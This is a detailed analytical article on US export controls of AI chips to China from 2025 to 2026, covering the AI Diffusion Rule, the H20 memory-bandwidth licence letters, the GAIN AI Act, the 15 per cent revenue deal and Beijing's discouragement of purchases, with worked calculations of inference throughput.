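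The rule restricted renting chips much less. Approved operators needed permission to train the most advanced closed models for customers headquartered outside the first group. BIS exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best openly published one, so the definition would change as open models improved. Customers could still rent chips for inference, and BIS said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on data centres in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore have kept renting chips to serve its users or to train smaller models.

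A quota measured in TPP also doesn't account for memory. An H200 would have used up no more of the quota than an H100, despite its faster memory, and an H20 would have used up none, because it is too weak to be covered by 3A090.a. The rule did require companies notifying BIS of sales of weaker chips to China to state the chips' memory bandwidth and the aggregate TPP of any cluster the chips would join.

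### Objections and replies

NVIDIA vice president Ned Finkle, in a company statement, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and argued that it would weaken American companies without making the country safer. He also complained that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs. This last objection was weak, because few gaming chips are powerful enough to fall under 3A090.a, and the rule kept an existing exception that let companies sell those chips to most of the world without applying for a licence.

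The complaint about secrecy was better founded, since BIS invited public comments only after issuing the rule. Anticipating the complaint, the agency gave companies four months to study the rule and comment before most of it applied. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), described the rule as the product of a broad interagency process and expected the concerns behind it to outlast the Biden administration.

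Fortune reported that Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out computing power worldwide, also lobbied against the rule. The limits of 7, 25 and 50 per cent would have given the US government a say in where such companies built data centres. John Neuffer, head of the chip makers' association SIA, warned that the rule would surrender strategic markets to competitors.

BIS had partly anticipated this argument by requiring approved operators to show that they did not depend on AI chips from Chinese companies. The biggest data centres would have had to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and most would presumably have chosen NVIDIA. But buyers that ran into a country's quota would have had no such reason to stay with American chips. The number of these buyers that NVIDIA lost would have depended on whether Chinese makers had chips to spare for export.

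Allied governments and members of Congress also objected, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The list of 18 allies included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, so a data-centre company in Warsaw would have faced a quota that its competitor in Berlin would not. Fatih Oktay argued in *The US AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to their willingness to side with the United States against China. The extra allocation for countries that gave assurances supports this reading.

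Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would "build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" and protect national security without stifling innovation, Fox Business reported. BIS said a three-year plan would make the rules more predictable for industry. But BIS did not set allocations beyond 2027, although data centres last much longer than three years.

Neither side's forecasts were properly tested, so there is no evidence on whether the quotas would have reduced smuggling or how many customers would have turned to Chinese chips.

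### A rule on paper only

On 13 May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recounts that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the agency, had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and stifled American innovation, and it promised a replacement. The same day it issued three guidance documents, which the research company Kharon considered more narrowly aimed at China's access to chips.

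In practice the controls went back to those of December 2024. But BIS had only issued a press release, and the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. An exporter that sent 5,000 H100s to a company in Poland without a licence would have been breaking the published regulations, even though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, by the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), still described "significant uncertainty" among exporters.

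According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a new version of the rule to the White House budget office for review on 26 February that year and withdrew it about two weeks later.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether BIS could set the rule aside in this way. GAO answered in May 2026 in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Commerce Department had argued that the press release only told the public how it would use its discretion, and that the formal repeal was still to come. GAO agreed that the repeal was not yet final, but found that a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury noted that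 BIS had not done so and had not said whether it would. Companies still had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

The uncertainty mattered most for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, since exporters could not tell whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, and added that data-centre operators otherwise following the rules could keep using the chips they had. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap might have let Chinese firms buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, without licences, and that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed. Any gap would have been shorter than 18 months, since BIS had announced only a year before the confirmation that it would not enforce the rule.

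### What BIS kept in November 2026

BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It removed the country allocations, the small-order exception and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster identifies two important parts that BIS kept.

A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies send controlled chips to private firms that develop, make or store products for customers outside the D:5 countries and Macau. For example, a seller can send chips to a server factory in Thailand without a licence, and the factory can build them into servers for a customer in Europe. The factory cannot be in a D:5 country, and companies using the exception must record how many controlled items enter and leave each site.

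The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which dates from the AI Diffusion Rule. It keeps an advanced AI chip made in Taiwan under US law wherever the chip goes, even where no licence is required. In November 2026, BIS relied on this reach when it began requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to Chinese companies, because most of those chips come from Taiwan.

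## April 2025: a limit on memory bandwidth

On 9 April 2025, when most of the AI Diffusion Rule was not yet in effect, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 processing limits, so the government based the new requirement on the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. In its report for the quarter that ended on 27 April, NVIDIA said the requirement covered the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to sales to China and the other D:5 countries, and to companies elsewhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries.

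AMD told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that its MI308 chip faced a requirement covering the same destinations. The Commerce Department then confirmed that it was issuing new licensing requirements for the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025).

The government told NVIDIA that the new licence requirement addressed the risk of H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Since 2022 BIS had required a licence for chips going into such machines, but only if the exporter knew about the use. The H20's single-precision speed is commonly given as 44 teraflops, so about 4,500 H20s installed close together would reach 200 petaflops, the level at which BIS counts a system as a supercomputer. Chinese internet companies were ordering far more than that. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy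 group, put recent orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent at about $16 billion. After 9 April NVIDIA needed a licence for every H20 it sold to China, whatever it knew about the buyer's plans.

### Thresholds in a letter

NVIDIA did not publish any numbers. They became known through Intel, which told its Chinese clients that it too would need licences for some AI chips. The Financial Times reported this on 16 April, and Reuters passed it on in a story that appeared as The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. According to Intel, a chip needed a licence if it reached any one of three thresholds:

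| Measure | Threshold (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Total DRAM bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Input-output bandwidth | 1,100 | 1,028 |
| The two added together | 1,700 | 5,028 |

The H20 has almost three times both the permitted memory bandwidth and the permitted total bandwidth. If "input-output bandwidth" means what BIS now calls interconnect bandwidth, the H20's links to other chips would not alone have subjected it to the controls.

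Intel's Gaudi chips were also well above the limits. Intel had planned a Chinese version of its Gaudi 3 that could perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to TrendForce, a market research company. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, the same as the H20's. So at least two American companies had designed chips with processing power just under the 2023 limit and fast memory, and the new thresholds ruled these chips out.

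The memory bandwidth threshold was low for 2025. The first version of NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, already exceeded it, with a bandwidth of about 1,555 gigabytes per second.

The combined threshold restricts designers further. A chip that reads its memory at 1,399 gigabytes per second can have only 300 gigabytes per second for its links, and a chip with links as fast as the H20's must keep its memory bandwidth below 672. This makes it harder to compensate for slow memory by using more chips. Three chips that each hold a third of a model can read their parts at the same time, which triples the effective memory bandwidth, but they must exchange results at every layer, and slow links lengthen those exchanges, which reduces the gain.

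The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably imposed the requirement through "is-informed" letters, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. BIS uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain sales, without publishing a rule. The law firm thought BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling chips while it worked out a new policy. Neither NVIDIA nor AMD named the legal provision in its filing, but one in the supercomputer controls fits, because it allows BIS to impose a licence requirement on companies "individually by specific notice".

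The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement quickly by letter, but the requirement applies to the company that receives the letter, leaving other companies unsure whether they need a licence. A distributor that already owned H20s and had received no letter could argue that it was free to resell them to China, though doing so would have been risky because the department had publicly named the chip.

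A company designing a new chip had even less guidance. NVIDIA's description suggests that a chip needs a licence if it matches the H20, which reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second. By Intel's numbers, a chip with half that speed would also need one. The press reports don't explain how to measure the speeds. Suppose a chip reads its memory at 1,000 gigabytes per second and has links that carry 400 in each direction. Its total is 1,800 if both directions count, so it needs a licence, but 1,400 if only one counts, so it doesn't. A designer without a letter would have had to ask BIS or stay well below the limits.

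BIS first published definitions of the two measures in a January 2026 rule. The memory limit in that rule, 6,500 gigabytes per second, is more than four times the one Intel described, but it determines which licence applications get case-by-case review, not which chips need a licence.

### What the letters cost NVIDIA and AMD

NVIDIA first estimated a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 chips it could no longer sell and for materials it had agreed to buy. It booked only $4.5 billion at the end of the quarter because it was able to reuse some of the materials. Many accounts still give the upper estimate of $5.5 billion.

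The charge does not include lost sales. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the letter arrived that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth (NVIDIA, 2025). For the following quarter, it expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue and to earn $45 billion in total revenue. NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter of the letter still grew 69 per cent from a year earlier, and its net profit was $18.8 billion.

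In NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress complained that the government had given the company no grace period to sell its H20 stock, although the previous administration had approved sales of the chip. She also said the H20 had no market outside China, but NVIDIA sold some of its stock elsewhere in the next quarter, for a benefit of $180 million, as Fortune (2025) reported.

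AMD's estimate was closer. It had warned of charges of up to about $800 million and booked about that amount in the second quarter of 2025. AMD (2025) reported an operating loss of $134 million for the quarter, which would have been an operating profit of more than $600 million without the charge.

### Why generating text depends on memory speed

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the user's prompt, and because all of the prompt's tokens are available at the start, the chip can work on many of them at once. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

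For each new token, the chip rereads the weights and also reads the KV cache. This cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. The model uses them to relate the new token to the earlier text, and storing them means the chip doesn't have to recalculate them each time.

The chip does very little arithmetic with this data. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so if a weight takes up one byte, the chip does two operations per byte read. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 590 operations per byte. With a single user, it therefore uses less than half a per cent of its processing power during decode and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

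The time per token is then simply

time = bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

For a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, and a conversation short enough for the KV cache not to matter, this gives

H100: 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 20.9 milliseconds

H20: 70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds

Chip at the April 2025 limit: 70 GB ÷ 1,400 GB/s = 50 milliseconds

These times correspond to about 48 tokens per second for the H100, 57 for the H20 and 20 for a chip at the limit. Real speeds would be lower because software doesn't reach the full advertised bandwidth, but the ratios between the chips should be about right. The H20 is faster than the H100 at this task, despite much lower processing power. A chip at the limit takes almost three times as long as the H20. Developers can design models that read less data from memory per token, which speeds up generation on all three chips.

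### What changes with many users

Companies rarely run a chip for one user at a time. They batch requests from many users, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it for the whole batch. Each added user increases the arithmetic but not the memory traffic for the weights, so at some point processing power becomes the limit.

For the 70-gigabyte model, each token takes 140 billion operations. An H20, at 296 trillion operations per second, needs 0.47 milliseconds for this, and an H100 needs 0.07. Processing power becomes the limit when the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, which happens at 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. The table gives the total tokens per second across all users, again leaving out the KV cache. Its last column describes an imaginary H20 with its memory slowed to the April 2025 limit.

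| Users in the batch | H100 | H20 | H20 slowed to 1,400 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 | 20 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 | 640 |
| 64 | 3,060 | 2,110 | 1,280 |
| 256 | 12,250 | 2,110 | 2,110 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. With 256 users, the slowed chip is as fast as the real H20, because processing power limits both. If all AI services worked like this, a limit on memory bandwidth would add little to what the limit on TPP had already achieved.

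The KV cache changes the result because each user has a separate one, so the chip can't read it once for several users. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits per number, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. An H100 that holds 70 gigabytes of weights has room for only three such conversations.

Companies therefore spread the model over a server with eight chips. Eight H100s have room for the weights and about 170 conversations of this length. Eight H20s, with 768 gigabytes of memory, have room for about 210. In both servers the chips need about 24 milliseconds to read everything once, and the arithmetic takes less time, even on the H20s. Not counting the time the chips spend exchanging results, the H100 server produces about 7,300 tokens per second and the H20 server about 8,900. If the H20s' memory ran at 1,400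 gigabytes per second, the same server would produce about 3,100 tokens per second.

The H20's advantage is greatest for long conversations and long answers. The H100 is much faster at reading prompts. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 1,400 trillion operations, not counting the work of relating the tokens to one another. An H100 does this in 0.7 seconds and an H20 in 4.7 seconds, while either chip reads the weights in about 20 milliseconds. Training on existing text also favours the H100, because in both cases the chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once. A company that owns both kinds of chip can read prompts on the H100 and write answers on the H20.

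### Why inference became a policy concern

When BIS wrote its rules in 2022 and 2023, training seemed to matter most, because running a finished model for one user took little computing power by comparison. Two developments had made this less true by 2025.

The first was the reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they generally do better on hard problems when they write more. Researchers call this test-time compute. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes almost three minutes at the single-user speed calculated above for the H20, and more than eight minutes on a chip at the April 2025 limit. Long chains also fill up the KV cache, which creates the kind of work the H20 does best. Kress told investors in May 2025 that NVIDIA was seeing "a sharp jump in inference demand". Microsoft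 alone had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter, five times as many as a year earlier.

The other development was in training, where developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models. The model attempts each problem many times, which is decode work, and the developer then adjusts its weights to reward the good attempts. If the model makes 16 attempts at each of 500 problems, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, it has to generate 160 million tokens before the developer adjusts the weights once.

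The rates above give an estimate of the work for this round, since the text averages 10,000 tokens in length while the model is writing it. Adjusting the weights takes about six operations per weight for each token. The table gives the result in server-hours, for eight-chip servers that do all their arithmetic at 8 bits and at full speed. They wouldn't in practice, so the second column is especially optimistic.

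| Chips in the server | Generating the attempts | Adjusting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| H20 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| H20 slowed to 1,400 GB/s | 14.3 | 7.9 |

The H20 is poorly suited to the second half of the job, adjusting the weights. But a Chinese developer that already owned H800s, which are as fast as H100s at arithmetic, could use them for that and use H20s to generate the text. A limit on memory bandwidth would nearly triple the number of chips or the time needed to generate the text. The 2023 rule implicitly relied on a distinction between chips for training and chips for inference that no longer held.

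### The case for a limit and the case against

In April 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Commerce Department to argue for a limit. It said the H20's memory made the chip valuable for reinforcement learning, test-time compute and generating synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). Several members of Congress and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had already called for restrictions on the H20.

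The calculations above support the technical part of this argument. The limits on TPP and performance density did not adequately restrict decode, which was becoming a larger part of both serving and training. Slow memory is also harder to work around than the slow links of the H800. DeepSeek compensated for those links by transferring data while the chips were calculating, but a chip does too little calculation during decode to cover the time it spends reading memory. The remaining options are to buy more chips or redesign the model.

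The limit's effect also depended on the chips Chinese companies already had. H20 sales in 2024 were an estimated $12 to 15 billion, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China*, and NVIDIA sold another $4.6 billion in the weeks before the letter. The requirement did not affect those chips. China would have had far fewer of them if BIS had included memory bandwidth in its 2023 rule.

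NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the limit in May 2025, telling investors that China's AI industry would keep developing with or without American chips and that the restrictions only protected Chinese chip makers from competition. In his view, the company that supplies China, where half of the world's AI researchers are based, is best placed to lead elsewhere. He put the Chinese market at $50 billion and called it effectively closed to American companies. He also said that NVIDIA could not reduce the Hopper design, the basis of the H100 and H20, any further to comply. NVIDIA could presumably have slowed the memory, but few customers would have wanted such a chip.

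Chinese commentators often agreed with Huang. Exovera's *Chinese Views on BIS Licensing Requirements for NVIDIA H20 Chips* (2025) found that Chinese media frequently predicted that the restrictions would speed up domestic chip development and help Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips. Fewer reports acknowledged that Chinese companies still relied on foreign chips.

Both NVIDIA and the Chinese media had reasons to present the limit as self-defeating. Their argument is also weaker in the short run than in the long run. A closed market gives Huawei more customers but not more factories or high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei could replace the H20 only as fast as it could make chips. Over several years, guaranteed sales could well pay for Huawei to become a stronger competitor. The policy didn't last long enough to test this, because the government began to license H20 sales in July 2025.

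NVIDIA has a stronger complaint about how BIS acted. The company had designed a chip to meet published limits and sold it openly for more than a year before BIS made it unsellable overnight with a private letter. NVIDIA warned investors that any new product might also be restricted by the time it was ready. BIS could reply, as it had about its 2022 rule, that advance notice would have led to stockpiling, and the $16 billion in recent orders suggests that stockpiling had already started.

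### The GAIN AI Act

A group of senators tried to write the thresholds into law. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, first proposed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Tom's Hardware noted that this version already included a memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second among its criteria.

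In November 2025 Banks and five other senators from both parties also introduced it in the U.S. Congress as the separate *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's definition of an advanced chip includes everything in 3A090, repeats that entry's thresholds for TPP and performance density, and adds

- a total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more,
- an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more, or
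- a sum of the two of 1,700 or more.

Intel gave its clients the same numbers, so the press reports were very likely accurate. The senators defined TPP and performance density by reference to BIS's rules but did not define either kind of bandwidth, so a company would still have had to guess whether to count links in one direction or both. They excluded chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Otherwise the bill would have covered gaming cards such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which reads its memory at about 1,790 gigabytes per second.

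An applicant for a licence to sell a covered chip to China would have had to announce the sale publicly and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips instead. The applicant would also have had to certify that it was not offering foreign customers better prices and that it had no backlog of American orders. BIS would have had to refuse any application without these certifications.

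For the H20, the backlog rule would have mattered most. Few American companies wanted H20s, so their right to buy them first would rarely have stopped a sale. But the backlog rule also covered orders for comparable chips that use a similar production process or supply. TSMC makes the H20 and NVIDIA's much stronger Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so unfilled American orders for Blackwell chips might have blocked H20 sales to China.

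The two sides disagreed about whether exports to China left American customers with fewer chips. NVIDIA said that selling the H20 did not affect its supply of other products. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the H20 and Blackwell chips contain the same components and come from the same factories, so NVIDIA could make more Blackwell chips instead. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, argued that demand for NVIDIA's chips had exceeded supply since 2022, and that any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere. NVIDIA's accounts partly support McGrail, since the company reused some of its H20 materials after the April letter. But it also wrote off $4.5 billion, so finished H20s and some of their parts had no other use. The case for a trade-off is therefore stronger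 for future production than for existing stock.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told Congress that the requirements would be impossible to meet in practice and would permanently damage demand for American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would restrict even chips that pose no threat to national security, because it gives American buyers a right of first refusal whether or not the foreign buyer is dangerous. Microsoft and Amazon, which compete for NVIDIA's chips, supported the act.

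The White House opposed the amendment. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, urged Republican senators in September 2025 to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate kept it and passed its defence bill 77 to 20 in October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House bill had no such provision, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to include it.

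Lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill in December 2025. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story, described the outcome as a major win for NVIDIA, whose chief executive had visited Congress that week. Supporters of tighter controls turned to another bill, the SAFE Act, which would have written the existing limits on chip sales to China into law. A year later the House added three other export control bills to its next defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) did not list the GAIN AI Act among the additions.

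## July to December 2025: H20 sales reopen and Beijing discourages them

On 14 July 2025, three months after the April letter, NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again. The licence requirement stayed in force, but NVIDIA said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. The company hoped to start deliveries soon. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently met President Trump and that he also announced the news on Chinese state television.

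Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision on television the next day. He said that the H20 was only NVIDIA's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to trade talks in which China had agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. S&P Global noted that on 2 July the Commerce Department had already lifted another recent restriction, the licence requirements on chip-design software for China.

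Lutnick's ranking was fair for processing power but left out the H20's memory and interconnect, which were the reason for the April restriction. The argument about dependence is stronger, but it holds only if Chinese companies are free to keep buying.

Members of Congress asked Trump to reconsider. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, former officials worried more broadly that the government was trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or revenue. Earlier administrations had rejected China's attempts to negotiate over export controls.

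### The 15 per cent share

In August NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for export licences. McKay, in *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*, traces the deal to a meeting at which Trump reportedly told Huang he wanted NVIDIA to pay the country something. Trump later said he had first asked for 20 per cent. According to the Financial Times, as quoted in Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025), no American company had ever agreed to such a payment for an export licence.

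McKay estimated that the 15 per cent share could bring in over $1 billion a quarter if sales returned to earlier levels. That is plausible, since NVIDIA had expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the quarter after the April letter, and 15 per cent of that is $1.2 billion.

Lawyers doubted that the government could collect the money. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Tax Policy Center considered the payment effectively an export tax. But TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and those shipped from there to China never pass through a US state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that this weakens the constitutional objection.

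The Export Control Reform Act poses a more serious problem for the government, because it prohibits fees for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, wherever the goods come from. Members of Congress cited both provisions in a letter of 11 September 2025 and called the arrangement unlawful (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

Lawfare argued that a percentage of sales is a fee under the act. This seems a better reading than treating the payments as a separate, voluntary agreement, as the administration could have argued, because the companies had to agree to pay before they could get licences. Thea Kendler, who had overseen export licensing under President Biden, was more cautious, telling Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky" even for side deals outside the licensing process.

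When the White House confirmed the deal, its spokesperson, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics, Tom's Hardware reported. The State Department charges arms manufacturers an annual fee, but Congress authorised that fee, and it doesn't depend on the value of their exports. NVIDIA and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue but were unlikely to do so, because both wanted the licences.

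BIS granted NVIDIA its first H20 licences in August. In a filing that month, quoted by Capital Brief, the company said officials expected the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue, but that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. In December, Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell China a stronger chip, the H200, for which the administration chose a 25 per cent import tariff instead of a share of revenue.

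### Beijing's response

Chinese regulators began discouraging purchases before NVIDIA had shipped any chips under the new licences. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders locate it or shut it down. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require them, the Chip Security Act, in May. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch, and the agency published no evidence of one.

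In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had sent notices urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, and had asked some of them why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks about making Chinese developers dependent on American technology had offended senior Chinese officials. Later that month NVIDIA reportedly told suppliers to pause work on the H20.

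Beijing increased the pressure over the autumn. According to the Financial Times, the cyberspace agency told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies in September to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for China. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for NVIDIA chips, at first to enforce the guidance and then also to find smuggled chips. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

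Most of this guidance was private, so companies had no published rule to consult, just as American sellers had none after the April letters. The regulators' security concern had some basis, given what some American lawmakers were proposing. But officials also questioned companies about buying Chinese chips and extended the guidance to ordinary commercial use. The security concern doesn't explain those steps, but a desire to protect demand for Huawei and other domestic chip makers does.

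### What NVIDIA sold

In August, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October if geopolitical issues eased. The US government's 15 per cent share would have been $300 million to $750 million. In November, Kress said NVIDIA had sold about $50 million worth that quarter, out of total revenue of $57 billion. At the usual price of $10,000 to $12,000 per chip, that is between 4,000 and 5,000 H20s. The government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

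Kress said that large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. But demand had been strong until the April letter, and Chinese chip makers can't have replaced NVIDIA's supply so quickly, which suggests that Beijing's guidance was the main reason. Some sales of American AI chips continued, and AMD reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

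### The RTX Pro 6000D

NVIDIA had meanwhile been designing chips that needed no licence. In July, when it announced the return of the H20, it also introduced an RTX Pro card for China, promoted for simulating factories. The card, usually called the RTX Pro 6000D or RTX 6000D, uses GDDR7, the memory found on gaming cards, instead of HBM. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the card's memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the April threshold of 1,400.

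Cards of this type have no NVLink and exchange data over their server connection, which carries 64 gigabytes per second each way. Adding both directions to the memory bandwidth gives

1,398 + 128 = 1,526 GB/s

which is also below the combined threshold of 1,700.

The RTX Pro 6000D's slow links matter when several cards share a model. For example, eight chips might divide 70 gigabytes of weights and serve 32 users with short conversations. To generate one token for each user, each chip reads its 8.75 gigabytes of weights, which takes 6.3 milliseconds on the 6000D and 2.2 on the H20. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, each chip also sends about 150 megabytes to the others, which adds 2.3 milliseconds on the 6000D and 0.3 on the H20. The total is about 8.6 milliseconds on the 6000D and 2.5 on the H20. The 6000D therefore takes 3.4 times as long, compared with 2.9 times for the memory reads alone.

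Analysts at JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley expected NVIDIA to make between 1.5 and 2 million of the cards in the second half of 2025. Large Chinese companies showed little interest, and Reuters reported in September that they found the card expensive at about 50,000 yuan, or $7,000. They could buy a smuggled RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, for less than half as much. A comparison of memory bandwidth for the money supports their view:

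| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Reported price in China | GB/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | $10,000–12,000 | 330–400 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 | about $7,000 | 200 |
| RTX 5090, smuggled | 1,792 | under $3,500 | over 510 |

The RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, however, so a large model has to be split over more cards.

Buyers also waited because they hoped the US government would soon allow stronger chips (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Demand for the RTX Pro 6000D was already weak when the cyberspace agency told buyers to stop ordering it, so its poor sales don't show the effect of the guidance as clearly as the H20's do.

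### Cards still on sale in late 2026

In August 2025, NVIDIA also released a modified gaming card in China, the RTX 5090 D v2. It has 24 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, down from 32 gigabytes and 1,792 gigabytes per second in the earlier Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D. NVIDIA evidently believed that the April thresholds applied to gaming cards too.

The card's processing power sits just under a different limit. NVIDIA advertises 2,375 trillion operations per second at 4 bits with sparsity, so the TPP is

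2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

which is 50 below the limit for chips not meant for data centres. The card can therefore have twice the H20's processing power, because BIS's test depends on how NVIDIA designs and markets the chip, whatever the buyer does with it.

In 2026, reports circulated that China had banned the RTX 5090 D v2. The card maker Colorful denied them in June and launched a new model (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

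By October 2026, Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million NVIDIA gaming and workstation cards in a year to make up for a shortage of AI computing power, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. China's AI chip production had doubled that year but still fell short of demand.

Buyers most wanted a new card, the RTX Pro 5500. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), it has 84 gigabytes of GDDR7 and as many processing cores as the RTX 5090. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), and orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. The companies planned to use the cards mainly for inference.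 One card can hold a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights in its memory.

NVIDIA sells the RTX Pro 5500 as compliant with US rules, so its memory bandwidth is presumably also below 1,400 gigabytes per second. If so, Chinese companies were offering roughly the H20's old price for a card with about a third of its memory bandwidth, a year after rejecting a similar card at $7,000. They needed computing power and had stopped expecting better chips.

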